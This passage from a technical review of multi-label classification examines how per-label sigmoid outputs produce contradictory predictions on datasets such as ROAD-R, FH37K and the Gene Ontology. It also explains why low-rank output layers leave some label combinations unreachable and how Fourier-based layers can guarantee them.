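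They also compared two approaches that both assume independence. One convolutional network with an output for every label reached a macro-F1 of 0.520 on the abstracts and 0.470 on Reuters, whereas separate networks of the same type reached 0.645 and 0.558. Part of the difference comes from a weighted loss that gives rare labels more influence. Without the weighting, the separate networks fell to 0.445 on Reuters, below the shared network. Details unrelated to the independence assumption can therefore change macro-F1 by as much as the assumption is supposed to lower it. Separate networks also take longer to train when there are many labels. On RCV1-v2 they needed about 12 hours, compared with 5.4 for one of the BERT-based models.

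*HyperLabel*, a recent paper, reports gains from a model that links all the labels that occur together in a training example and uses these links to compute a vector for each label. The paper compares the model with eight other methods on seven datasets. It emphasises two improvements in macro-F1 over MulSupCon, from 0.175 to 0.193 on Delicious (web bookmarks, 983 labels) and from 0.342 to 0.370 on Bibtex (references, 159 labels). Another of the eight methods, C-GMVAE, had already reached 0.193 and 0.350, so HyperLabel ties the best earlier method on Delicious and beats it by 0.020 on Bibtex. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network with the same encoder trained with binary cross-entropy.

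The researchers also tested the model with one part removed at a time, and these tests are more informative. The table gives macro-F1 on three of the datasets.

| Version | Bibtex | Drug side effects | Bookmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.370 | 0.668 | 0.302 |
| Without the links between labels | 0.354 | 0.665 | 0.273 |
| With a simpler feature encoder | 0.364 | 0.665 | 0.285 |

The links helped most on Bookmarks, which has 208 labels, most of them rare. This model also computes one sigmoid per label, so its output is factorised and the gain must come from better per-label probabilities. That fits the earlier point that marginal dependence lets a learner share examples between similar labels, which helps most when a label has few examples of its own.

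### When labels stop occurring together

A model that has learned which labels occur together can make errors on data where they occur together less often. Suppose 90% of the training photographs that show a surfboard also show the sea. A new photograph shows a surfboard in front of a blurred blue area, and such a blur is four times as likely in a surfboard photograph without the sea as in one with it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of sea are 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. If the photograph comes from a shop's catalogue, where only 5% of surfboard photographs show the sea, the correct odds are 1/19 × 1/4, a probability of 0.013. The model would still use the 90% rate from training, so it would label a painted wall as sea.

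According to Tian and colleagues, the correlations their model learns improve predictions as long as future data come from the same population, with the same relationships between the labels and unmeasured variables. Read and Hollmén's example of two people tagging photographs shows how this condition can fail. City scenes seldom include a beach, so the person tagging beaches might partly guess from the other's "urban" tags. Those guesses would be wrong for a city on the coast.

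Predicting the labels separately doesn't remove this risk, because the weight vector for sea can still rely on encoder features that respond to surfboards. For the training population this is correct, since the best estimate of P(sea | x) uses everything in x. Separate prediction removes only the second route that a chain adds, from the predicted surfboard label to the sea label, through which a false surfboard detection can also produce a false sea prediction.

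Separate outputs are easier to correct when only the frequency of a label changes. If a label's share of the data moves from π to π′, and the inputs with and without the label look the same as before, the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × [π′ (1 − π)] / [π (1 − π′)]

If the sea appeared in 30% of the training photographs and appears in 5% of the catalogue, the formula reduces the estimate for the surfboard picture from 0.69 to 0.22. The network would no longer assign the label, although the estimate is still far above 0.013 because the formula doesn't account for surfboards. A joint model would need a correction for each combination of labels whose frequency had changed.

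The peptide study tested how misleading label information affects a joint model. It hid one confirmed activity of each peptide, gave the model another, and had it rank the remaining three. The model ranked the hidden activity first for 74.65% of peptides, only marginally better than separate classifiers, which can't use the extra information. When the model was given a confirmed activity from a different peptide instead, the figure fell to 61.45%. The features and the model were unchanged, so the wrong label caused the drop of about 13 points. This was much larger than the gain from a correct label, although the experiment used only one random reassignment.

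Modelling dependence between labels can also help when the data's distribution shifts over time. In *Multi-Label Transfer Learning in Non-Stationary Data Streams* (2025), a classifier that modelled pairs of labels did better on all three measures than a version that predicted each label separately. The comparison used only one dataset, with 14 labels, because modelling the pairs required too much computation to test on the others.

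## Contradictory predictions: their causes and how often they occur

A contradictory prediction is a combination of predicted labels that breaks at least one rule about which combinations are allowed, such as labeling a traffic light both red and green. Anyone who has the rules can detect such a prediction without knowing the correct labels.

Many wrong predictions contain no contradiction. For example, a classifier may label a green light "red only", which is an admissible combination. If the correct labels always obey the rules, a contradictory prediction has at least one wrong label, but the contradiction alone is not enough to identify it. Improbable combinations don't necessarily break a rule either. Few holiday photographs show a surfboard without the sea, but no rule forbids it, and such images may be common in a shop's catalogue. A contradictory prediction can even be the best one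 for a given loss. For the input with exactly one of three labels, predicting no labels gave the lowest Hamming loss.

Contradictions can appear in the probabilities or only in the final decisions. Kourmpetis, van Dijk and ter Braak (2013) draw this distinction for a hierarchy of protein functions in *Gene Ontology consistent protein function prediction*. Suppose sea implies sky, and a network assigns probabilities of 0.8 to sea and 0.7 to sky. These probabilities are contradictory because sea cannot be more likely than sky, but thresholding at 0.5 assigns both labels, which is consistent. If the probabilities are 0.6 for sea and 0.4 for sky, the same threshold assigns sea without sky, so the decisions are contradictory too. When all labels have the same threshold, decisions can break an implication only if the probabilities already do, so studies that check probabilities report higher rates.

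### Inaccurate probabilities

If the per-label probabilities are correct and the threshold is 0.5, the decisions cannot break a rule that links two labels, apart from one kind of exact tie. The proof uses the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a rule forbids label 1 from having the value v_1 while label 2 has the value v_2. Because the rule always holds, at least one label must have a different value:

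1 = P(y_1 ≠ v_1 or y_2 ≠ v_2 | x) ≤ P(y_1 ≠ v_1 | x) + P(y_2 ≠ v_2 | x)

The classifier breaks the rule only if it predicts both values in the forbidden combination. It predicts "present" when the probability of presence is above 0.5 and "absent" otherwise.

- For "not both red and green", it would have to predict both as present. Each term on the right would then be below 0.5, so the sum would be below 1, which is impossible.
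- For "sea implies sky", it would have to predict sea as present and sky as absent. One term would be below 0.5 and the other at most 0.5, so the sum would again be below 1.
- For "at least one of red and green", it would have to predict both as absent. Each term would be at most 0.5, so the sum can equal 1, but only if both probabilities are exactly 0.5.

A classifier with correct probabilities therefore never predicts red and green together at this threshold, however ambiguous the picture is and however strongly the labels depend on each other. If a real network predicts both, at least one of its probabilities is wrong. The contradiction comes from that error, not from the independence assumption, and better estimates of the separate probabilities would remove it.

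The outputs also give a minimum size for the error. If the network gives red 0.7 and green 0.6, these sum to 1.3, but the true probabilities sum to at most 1, so the two errors must total at least 0.3. Where sea implies sky, the minimum total error is the amount by which the predicted probability of sea exceeds that of sky.

The argument assumes that all the probabilities are conditioned on the same information. This can be the shared features f(x) instead of x, because the true probabilities given f(x) obey the same inequality. The argument does not apply to separate classifiers that use different features. Suppose one classifier receives a sharp photograph and assigns sea a probability of 0.9, while another receives a blurred copy and assigns sky a probability of 0.4. Each probability may be correct given that classifier's input, yet the resulting decisions contradict each other. Given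 all the available evidence, the estimate for sky is too low.

### Combining separate decisions

Predictions can violate a rule over three or more labels even if every probability is correct. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of road scenes with logical rules, includes the rule that anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a distant figure is probably crossing, and is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist if it is, the probabilities could be 0.9 for crossing and 0.45 for each kind of road user. Thresholding at 0.5 makes the best decision for each label separately, but together the decisions predict that the figure is crossing and is neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist.

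The union bound still applies, but it has more terms. With three labels, each term can be as small as 1/3, so all of them can be below 0.5.

Changing the thresholds can also break rules over two labels. For labels A and B with thresholds t_A and t_B, the same reasoning shows when correct probabilities guarantee that the decisions obey a rule.

| Rule | Condition on the thresholds |
|---|---|
| Not both A and B | t_A + t_B is at least 1 |
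| A implies B | t_A is at least t_B |
| At least one of A and B | t_A + t_B is below 1 |
| At least one of n labels | The n thresholds add up to less than 1 |

Predictions cannot violate an implication between two labels if both labels use the same threshold. But thresholds high enough to prevent two mutually exclusive labels from being predicted together are too high to guarantee that at least one label is predicted, so no set of thresholds guarantees exactly one of several labels. With ten labels and one common threshold, for example, the threshold would have to be below 0.1 to prevent an empty prediction and at least 0.5 to prevent two labels from being predicted together.

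A lower threshold for a dangerous disease can therefore break an implication. If the thresholds are 0.2 for pneumonia and 0.5 for "lung abnormality", and their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the classifier reports pneumonia but no lung abnormality. Kourmpetis and colleagues tested a method that chooses the threshold with the best F-score for each protein function, and they note that its predictions may break the hierarchy. Such thresholds tend to be lower for rare labels, and specific functions are rarer than the general ones that include them, so the method tends to give specific functions lower thresholds, which can break implications.

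Weighting the training loss has the same effect as moving the threshold. Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on examples that have a label by w, to compensate for the label being rare. If q is the true probability, the expected loss is −w q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at

p = w q / (w q + 1 − q)

This output exceeds 0.5 when q exceeds 1/(1 + w). With w = 9, thresholding the output at 0.5 amounts to thresholding the true probability at 0.1, so two mutually exclusive labels can easily both pass.

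### Sampling from the product

Some programs draw a label combination at random instead of thresholding. If a light is red with probability 0.6 and green with probability 0.4, thresholding predicts red alone. Drawing each label separately predicts both colours in 24% of samples and neither in another 24%, although the light always shows exactly one colour. The probabilities are correct and the draws follow them, so the independence assumption alone causes these contradictions. Multiplying the probabilities to estimate the risk of a contradiction leads to the same error.

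Choosing the combination with the highest product of label probabilities gives the same result as thresholding each label at 0.5, except in ties, so it causes no additional contradictions. The measurements below cover only thresholded labels or the probabilities themselves, so they do not show how often sampling would break rules.

### Road scenes: missing labels or clashing ones

ROAD-R covers 22 road videos, each about eight minutes long. A model must draw boxes around road users and traffic lights and give each box a subset of 41 labels (10 kinds of agent, 19 actions and 12 locations). Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 rules by hand and kept only those that every annotated box obeys.

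| Form of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels exclude each other | 214 | A light is not both red and green |
| One label implies another | 1 | Whoever pushes an object is a pedestrian |
| One label implies at least one of several | 26 | Whatever is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist |
| At least one of several labels | 2 | Every box has an agent |

The other rule in the last row requires a location for every agent except traffic lights. Together, the rules allow 4,985,868 of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations, or about one in 440,000.

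Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models that differ in how they combine information from successive frames. More than 90% of the models' predictions broke at least one rule at a threshold of 0.1, where the rate was lowest, and 99% at 0.9. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) reports a minimum of 89% for the same experiment.

Most of the contradictions in these figures probably come from missing labels rather than clashing ones. Most predictions broke about two rules. A box with no labels breaks exactly two, because it lacks both an agent and a location. A box labelled only "car" also breaks two, because it lacks a location and the rules require a car to have at least one action. Raising the threshold removes labels and increases the violation rate. If clashing labels were the main cause, a higher threshold should reduce the rate, because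 two labels would be less likely to pass together. This remains an inference, because the published averages do not separate the two kinds of violation.

Correct probabilities would not prevent all of these omissions. The rule about locations involves 14 labels, so a common threshold would have to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, to guarantee that the decisions satisfy it, but the lowest threshold in the plots is 0.1. A detector may also draw a box where there is no road user. Predicting no labels would then be correct, but rules written for annotated boxes count it as a contradiction.

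Some of the violations are clearly errors in the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.5, all six models labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. *Machine Learning with Requirements* shows one model correctly labelling a light red, then labelling it both red and green in the next frame. Examples in the ROAD-R paper include a box labelled both pedestrian and cyclist. By the union bound, at least one probability in each of these pairs is wrong.

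More accurate models did not necessarily break fewer rules. RCGRU, a recurrent model, had a higher mean average precision than the simpler C2D (30.78 against 27.57) but also a higher violation rate. Average precision scores each label separately, so it does not measure whether the labels on one box contradict each other.

### Facial hair: counting the two kinds separately

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*, annotated 37,565 photographs of faces with 22 attributes of facial hair and baldness. The attributes are grouped, and each group covers every possibility. Beard area, for example, can be clean-shaven, chin only, side to side or not visible, so a prediction with none of these labels is incomplete. A prediction is impossible if it combines labels that exclude each other, such as clean-shaven and short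 beard, or omits a label that another one requires.

The dataset is called FH37K. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on it and applied them to 603,910 other photographs, with the following results.

| Training loss | Incomplete | Impossible | Images with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy, pretrained network | 240,761 | 6,001 | 40.86% |
| Binary cross-entropy, trained from scratch | 331,870 | 1,038 | 55.13% |
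| Focal loss, which emphasises difficult examples | 339,136 | 1,295 | 56.37% |
| BCE-MOON, which gives rare labels more weight | 31,512 | 313,044 | 57.05% |

For the pretrained network with ordinary binary cross-entropy, 98% of the contradictions were missing labels. Only 1% of all images had an impossible combination. That 1% may be too low, because the counts for the two faults add up to the number of failed images, so an image with both faults was counted only once. When a program assigned the highest-scoring label in each empty group, the number of impossible combinations rose to 11,134, or 1.84% of images.

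Wu and colleagues attribute the missing labels to the scarcity of positive examples, which they think makes models trained with binary cross-entropy predict too many negatives. Scarcity alone does not bias the estimated probabilities, because the true probabilities still minimize the expected loss. But when positives are scarce, many true probabilities are below 0.5, so thresholding can leave a group with no predicted label even when the estimates are perfect. Without knowing the true probabilities, nobody can tell how many of the 240,761 incomplete predictions arose this way and how many came from poor estimates.

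BCE-MOON reverses the pattern, as expected from the calculation for weighted losses. The extra weight raises the outputs for rare labels, so fewer groups are empty and more labels clash. Because the loss moves the outputs away from the true probabilities by design, BCE-MOON's impossible combinations are weaker evidence of poor learning than those of an unweighted network.

### What contradictions do to measured accuracy

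In *LogicNet*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) calculated accuracy both in the usual way and with contradictory outputs counted as errors. Their measure averages the accuracy on present labels and the accuracy on absent labels, so a classifier cannot score well merely by predicting that every label is absent. Where both papers tested the same method, the FH37K results come from the earlier classifiers.

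They also tested *CelebA-logic*, a version of the CelebA dataset, which has about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. The rules in CelebA-logic specify which attributes cannot occur together, such as "bald" and "receding hairline". None of them requires one label from a group to be present.

| Training method | FH37K, rules ignored | FH37K, contradictions as errors | FH37K, empty groups filled | CelebA-logic, rules ignored | CelebA-logic, contradictions as errors |
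|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary cross-entropy | 79.23 | 48.50 | 80.14 | 80.89 | 77.94 |
| BCE-MOON | 86.21 | 40.25 | 42.59 | 87.13 | 74.76 |
| Focal loss | 76.92 | 36.20 | 78.48 | 76.44 | 75.28 |
| Semantic loss | 80.30 | 57.74 | 76.43 | 80.66 | 77.72 |
| Fuzzy-logic penalty | 80.45 | 58.19 | 76.28 | 80.54 | 77.81 |
| LCP loss | 79.64 | 38.69 | 81.44 | 81.91 | 78.07 |
| LogicNet | 83.65 | 71.55 | 78.28 | 82.18 | 79.08 |

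The last four methods use the rules during training. Semantic loss is the negative log of the probability that the output satisfies the rules. The fuzzy-logic penalty replaces each rule with a score between 0 and 1. LCP loss penalises conflicts among the thresholded labels. LogicNet trains the classifier against a second network, which learns to recognise contradictory label sets partly from correct labels that a program has corrupted.

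With binary cross-entropy, accuracy on FH37K falls from 79.23% to 48.50% when contradictions count as errors. Giving each group that has no predicted label its highest-scoring label raises accuracy to 80.14%, so nearly all of the loss comes from missing labels. Accuracy on absent labels falls from 94.72% to 54.59%, about what one would expect if a single contradiction made every label of that image count as wrong. The 31-point drop therefore mostly reflects the number of images with a contradiction, and much less the number of wrong labels.

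On CelebA-logic, the same loss falls by only 2.95 points, from 80.89% to 77.94%. This fits the two-label argument, because a classifier with accurate probabilities can easily assign none of the labels in a group of four but cannot assign two labels that exclude each other. The datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules' form.

LogicNet has the highest accuracy on both datasets when contradictions count as errors and no program repairs the output. On FH37K, however, ordinary binary cross-entropy with filled groups does better than LogicNet with or without filling. Wu and colleagues also built FH41K, which adds photographs with rare attributes such as long beards. On FH41K, LogicNet reached 74.50% without filling and 81.53% with it, compared with 56.71% and 79.12% for binary cross-entropy. Focal loss with filled groups did best, at 82.85%. On these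 datasets, a better decision rule within each group can therefore also provide much of the gain from training with rules.

### Hierarchies and rising risks

The Gene Ontology is a standard vocabulary for describing what proteins do, arranged from general terms to specific ones. A protein that has a specific function must also have every more general function above it. Jiang, Nariai and colleagues (2008), in *Integration of relational and hierarchical network information for protein function prediction*, call this the true-path rule and give an example of a violation. A classifier gives a general term a probability of 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5, while a specific term under it passes. The prediction includes the specific function but not the general one. The protein in their example does have the general function, so rejecting it is an error.

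Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008), in *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, measured how often contradictory predictions occur. They trained separate support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) for 2,931 terms and converted the outputs into probabilities with a logistic regression for each term. For 2,000 proteins kept out of training, they compared the probabilities in 8.83 million pairs of a general term and a more specific one. The specific term had the higher probability in 10.96% of the pairs, or nearly 500 per protein.

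Most of these would not be visible in the final labels, because a pair such as 0.02 and 0.03 leads to two negative decisions. However, the difference was greater than 0.5 in 4,645 pairs, or more than two per protein on average. The specific term's probability must then be above 0.5 and the general term's below 0.5, so each of these pairs is a contradiction at the usual threshold. At least one of the two probabilities in each pair is also wrong by more than 0.25.

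One protein from this experiment shows that a contradiction between labels does not reveal which label is wrong. The classifiers correctly gave high probabilities to four intermediate functions but missed the more general "catalytic activity" and "transferase activity". Elsewhere in the hierarchy, they wrongly predicted "protein homodimerization activity" but correctly rejected two terms more general than it. Each logistic regression also used only the outputs for its own term, so some of the disagreement could arise even if every probability were correct given those outputs.

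Predicting a risk over several periods creates the same kind of rule, because anyone who develops diabetes within five years also does so within six. *Machine Learning with Requirements* tested this on participants in UK Biobank, a large health study, who were at least 40 years old and had no history of diabetes. Separate classifiers used 18 features to predict the risk of diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. With logistic regression or random forests, about 20% of participants received a lower predicted risk for a longer period than for a shorter one. With neural networks or XGBoost (a method that combines many decision trees), more than 99% did.

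The count is high partly because it includes decreases of any size. If the true risk rises only slightly each year, small independent errors in ten classifiers are enough to put two estimates in the wrong order. Thresholding at 0.5 would hide most of these reversals wherever all ten risks are low. Random forests had the fewest violations but also the lowest accuracy at five years, so, as with the road videos, following the rules did not guarantee accurate predictions.

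### A chest X-ray measurement from 2026

Moon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Clinically-Grounded Hierarchical Classification for Consistent Chest X-ray Interpretation*, arranged 54 labels into 9 regions, 17 sub-regions and 28 findings. Their baseline was a modern image network with one sigmoid output per label and no information about the hierarchy. They report that, on 3,403 images, the baseline was 92.77% consistent at a threshold of 0.5 and 70.16% consistent when they compared the probabilities directly. A version trained with penalties for breaking the hierarchy reached 94.96% and 74.26% on the same two measures.

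The 7.23% figure for the baseline can include predictions that don't contradict themselves, because the measure requires a finding to be no more probable than each sub-region where it could occur. Pneumonia can occur in either lung, so a correct prediction of pneumonia in the right lung alone would fail because "left lung" is absent. Doctors would want a rule that pneumonia implies at least one suitable location, and decisions can break that rule even when the probabilities are correct.

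It is also unclear what the 92.77% is a share of. Moon and colleagues define it as the share of images that pass every comparison, but they report an uncertainty of 0.047 percentage points. For a share of 3,403 images, the uncertainty would be about 0.44 points, nearly ten times as large. The reported uncertainty fits better with a share of all individual paths through the hierarchy, at 197 paths per image. If so, the share of images with at least one failure could be much higher than 7.23%.

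### Datasets with few contradictions

Contradictions are rare in some applications. In *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification*, Buleshnyi, Polova and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network, with two hidden layers and a sigmoid output for each label, on 11 small datasets that each have 6 to 174 labels and 1 to 344 rules.

| Dataset | Whole combination correct | Predictions that break a rule |
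|---|---|---|
| Image | 42.8% | 20.0% |
| Scene | 61.8% | 16.7% |
| Emotions | 26.4% | 10.7% |
| Yeast | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| Genbase | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| Medical | 51.5% | 0.1% |
| Business | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Arts | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Science | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| Enron | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| CAL500 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On seven of the datasets, at most 0.1% of the network's predictions broke rules, although it was never given the rules. A low violation rate does not mean that the predictions are correct. On CAL500, a collection of songs with 174 labels, the network broke no rules but did not get a single label combination right. A model that predicted the labels one after another, and so could represent dependence, broke rules for 3.6% of the same songs. The same model reduced the violations to zero or nearly zero on the four datasets at the top of the table.

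The form of the rules probably explains much of the variation. In the Medical dataset, the rules are simple implications, and a prediction with no labels satisfies all of them. A classifier that predicts few labels therefore rarely breaks them. In ROAD-R, a prediction with no labels breaks two rules at once, because every box needs an agent and nearly every agent needs a location. A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether the rules forbid labels or require them.

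### Training labels that break the rules

The two-label argument assumes that the rules always hold, but human-supplied training labels sometimes violate them. In the original CelebA annotations, *LogicNet* counts 1,503 images labelled both bald and with a receding hairline, 235 labelled with both a moustache and no beard, and 139 labelled as not male but with a beard. The first two pairs are contradictions only under particular definitions. CelebA has no definitive guide to its attributes, and Wu and colleagues chose the rules after others had labelled the images.

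A network can learn such contradictions without any estimation error. Suppose annotators mark 40% of a certain kind of photograph as bald only, 40% as having a receding hairline only, and 20% as both. Each label then has a probability of 0.6, so a network that has learned the annotations perfectly assigns both. The 1,503 images are less than 1% of CelebA, but they make up a larger share of the images labelled bald, where the contradiction matters. For CelebA-logic, Wu and colleagues corrected the validation and test labels but not the training labels, so networks may have learned some of the measured contradictions from the annotators' choices.

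Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided the problem in ROAD-R by dropping every rule that the annotations break. For example, they left out "it is not possible to both move towards and move away" because some boxes have both labels by mistake. This makes the violation rates easier to interpret, but a model that repeats the annotators' mistake no longer counts as contradicting itself. *Machine Learning with Requirements* describes a similar conflict, in which annotations place a vehicle in both an incoming and an outgoing lane. The paper calls it odd to train a model on labels known to be wrong and then correct the outputs that match them.

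Labels in the Gene Ontology are easy to repair because an implication determines which label is missing. Before training, Jiang and colleagues added all the more general terms for each recorded function, so their labels obey the true-path rule. When a photograph is labelled both bald and with a receding hairline, the rule that these labels exclude each other means only that one must be removed, and someone has to look at the picture to decide which.

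## Label combinations that no input can produce

An output layer can be unable to produce a label combination for any input, even though the combination is correct for some input and breaks no rule. This happens when there are fewer shared features than labels. The cause is geometric and separate from the independence assumption, but the two problems are easy to confuse because both affect whole combinations and arise in the same sigmoid layer.

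### Three labels and two features

Without offsets, label i has the score s_i = w_i · f(x). The feature vectors that make this score zero form a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. The classifier assigns the label only on one side of this hyperplane. Together, the n hyperplanes divide feature space into regions, each corresponding to one label combination. If a combination has no region, the classifier cannot predict it, even with a perfect encoder. Grivas and colleagues call such a combination "unargmaxable", meaning unreachable.

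Three lines through the origin cut a plane into six sectors, but three labels have eight combinations. Suppose the labels are sky, sea and beach, with weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Then for every photograph

s_beach = s_sky + s_sea

If the scores for sky and sea are both positive, the score for beach is positive too. The classifier therefore can't label a photograph taken from a ship as sky and sea without beach. It can't assign beach alone either, because two negative numbers never have a positive sum. Other weights exclude other combinations, but three different lines through the origin divide the plane into only six regions, so two of the eight combinations are always left out.

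Offsets help a little. If s_beach = s_sky + s_sea − 1, scores of 0.3 for sky and sea give beach a score of −0.4, so the classifier can label the ship photograph correctly. Still, no input can produce beach alone, so only seven of the eight combinations are reachable. A third feature, with suitable weights, would make all eight reachable.

### How many combinations are reachable

Grivas and colleagues count the regions with a formula that Cover published in 1965. For n labels, d features and no offsets, the number of reachable combinations is

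2 Σ_{j=0}^{d−1} C(n − 1, j)

The formula holds only if the weight vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. For three labels and two features, it gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6. The weights do not appear in the formula, so training affects which combinations are reachable but not how many. The table gives the count for twenty labels.

| Features | Reachable combinations | Share of all 1,048,576 |
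|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| 19 | 1,048,574 | all but two |
| 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| 5 | 10,072 | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 0.004% |

For the hospital records with 8,921 codes, 50 features make about 10^131 combinations reachable, out of more than 10^2685. This is a tiny share, but still far more than the roughly 10^24 ways of choosing up to seven codes. But at least half of the reachable combinations are useless. Reversing the sign of every feature reverses the sign of every score, so a layer that can output a given set of seven codes can also output the other 8,914. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether the combinations that doctors need are reachable.

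### Testing a combination with a linear programme

To test one combination, Grivas and colleagues look for the largest ball that fits inside its region. Let z_i be +1 if label i is present in the combination and −1 if it is absent. The test finds the feature vector f that makes the radius ε as large as possible, subject to

z_i (w_i · f) ≥ ε ‖w_i‖ for every label i

Dividing the left side by ‖w_i‖ gives the distance from f to the label's hyperplane, which is positive on the correct side. The constraints therefore keep the whole ball on the correct side of every hyperplane. Because they are linear in f and ε, the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. The regions widen without end, so the test also limits each feature to between −10,000 and 10,000 to keep the ball finite.

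For sky and sea without beach, the constraints require s_sky and s_sea to each be at least ε, so their sum must be at least 2ε. The constraint for beach requires the same sum to be at most −√2 ε. Both can hold only if ε is zero or negative, so the combination has no region.

The test uses only the weights of the output layer. With 50 processor threads, checking 10,000 combinations took between 20 minutes and three hours. No input can produce a combination that fails the test, except possibly one whose region has a radius below 10^−8, which the test can miss because of the solver's limited precision. A combination that passes may still be unreachable, because the encoder may never produce the feature vector that the solver found.

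### Unreachable combinations in three datasets

Grivas and colleagues trained separate classifiers on hospital records, biomedical abstracts and photographs. They placed a linear projection between the encoder and the output layer so that they could change the number of features without changing the encoder. They then tested whether each trained output layer could produce the correct label combinations for the test examples. The table gives the median number of unreachable combinations over three training runs.

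| Features | Hospital records (8,921 labels, 3,371 examples) | Abstracts (20,000 labels, 10,000 examples) | Photographs (8,933 labels, 10,000 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3,142 | 9,120 | 7,242 |
| 50 | 1,856 | 3,502 | 1,561 |
| 100 | 234 | 49 | 3 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With 50 features, the classifier for hospital records could not output the exact set of correct codes for 55% of the test records, whatever its input. One of these records has only seven codes.

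The encoders in these experiments produce 500, 768 and 2,432 features, and the tests found no unreachable combinations at the largest sizes tried, 400 or 500. The limit therefore mainly affects classifiers whose output layer has been narrowed to save memory, or that have far more labels than those tested here. Grivas and colleagues caution that even a perfect result on a test set guarantees nothing about combinations that appear later. The experiment also does not show how many errors the limit causes, since a classifier may get a record wrong for other reasons.

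A shortage of features does much less harm when a classifier has to choose a single class. Two features are then enough to let any number of classes be predicted. If the classes' weight vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, each class scores highest when the feature vector points in the same direction as its weight vector. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, found that 13 of 150 public language models had words or word fragments that could never be the top prediction, but these were very infrequent. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) likewise concludes that a narrow output layer limits the probabilities a language model can express but not its top prediction.

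### A layer that guarantees small label sets

No layer with fewer features than labels can produce every combination, but most inputs have only a few labels. A layer with 2k + 1 features can produce every combination of up to k labels, however many labels there are in total. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof based on work from 1985. Place the labels along a line at positions t_1 < t_2 < … < t_n, and give label i the weight vector (1, t_i, t_i², …, t_i^(2k)). Its score is then the value at t_i of a polynomial whose coefficients are the features. If k labels are present, the labels switch between present and absent at most 2k times along the line. A polynomial of degree 2k can cross zero at any 2k points, so some feature vector gives every label's score the right sign.

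For seven codes, 15 features would therefore be enough. The layer with 50 features missed the seven-code record because of its learned weights, not because 50 dimensions are too few. If there are at least 3k + 1 labels, 2k + 1 is also the smallest number of features that is enough. A layer needs 161 features to cover the hospital records' maximum of 80 codes.

Grivas and colleagues use waves instead of powers. They space the labels evenly around a circle, at angles t_i = 2π(i − 1)/n, and compute the scores, up to constant factors, as

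s_i = a_0 + Σ_{m=1}^{k} [ a_m cos(m t_i) + b_m sin(m t_i) ]

The 2k + 1 features are the coefficients a_0, a_m and b_m, and the cosines and sines are fixed weights. This is a discrete Fourier transform that keeps only the k lowest frequencies.

With six labels and k = 1, for example, the layer can output the third label alone with the wave cos(t_i − t_3) − 0.75. The score is 0.25 for the third label, −0.25 for its two neighbours and lower for the rest. The layer can also output two neighbouring labels together, but not the first and third without the second, because a single wave has only one peak.

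With 8,921 labels around the circle, however, the wave drops by only 0.00000025 between its peak and the nearest label. The region is therefore very small, and the encoder would have to set the features with extreme precision to reach it. To address this, Grivas and colleagues add d ordinary features with learned weights. The guarantee still holds because setting the added features to zero leaves the original Fourier layer.

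With 50 or more added features, the test confirmed that every test combination in all three datasets was reachable. With 25, it could not confirm five of the 10,000 combinations for the abstracts, probably because their regions were too small for the solver. Small regions were common, since only 8,174 of the 10,000 had a radius of at least 1, on a scale where features range up to 10,000.

The Fourier layer also predicted labels more accurately when d was at most 200. For the abstracts, it scored higher with d = 100 than an ordinary layer did with d = 200, using about half as many trainable parameters. But the Fourier layer had 2k + 1 extra features at every value of d, so the additional dimensions may account for some of the gain. The accuracy measure also covers only the eight or ten highest-scoring labels, regardless of the signs of their scores, so it does not directly test whether more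 combinations became reachable.

Training took about 25% less time. Grivas and colleagues attribute this to each label's starting probability, which is about k/n instead of one half. An ordinary layer could start from the same probabilities by using offsets.

### Making the regions larger

Grivas and colleagues left open whether a layer could guarantee large regions. Bangachev and colleagues study this question for search engines, which represent queries and documents as vectors. The documents correspond to labels and a query to an input. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the margin is the smallest distance between any score and zero. For the polynomial layer above, they can guarantee a margin of only about (2n)^(−2k), or around 10^−60 for seven codes out of 8,921. The best possible margin is roughly 1/(2√k), or about 0.2 for seven codes.

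A number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is provably both necessary and sufficient for a margin of this order. The expression equals about 50 for seven codes and 377 for 80, but it must be multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Random weight vectors almost always achieve such a margin once there are enough dimensions, which may explain why ordinary trained layers lost so few combinations at 200 features.

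Training can fail to find an arrangement of vectors that exists. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) adjusted the vectors directly so that every pair of documents would be the top two results for some query, and needed more than 18 dimensions for 100 documents. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each document as a yes-or-no decision. They needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents. Most of the dimensions in the earlier experiment were therefore due to its softmax-based loss.

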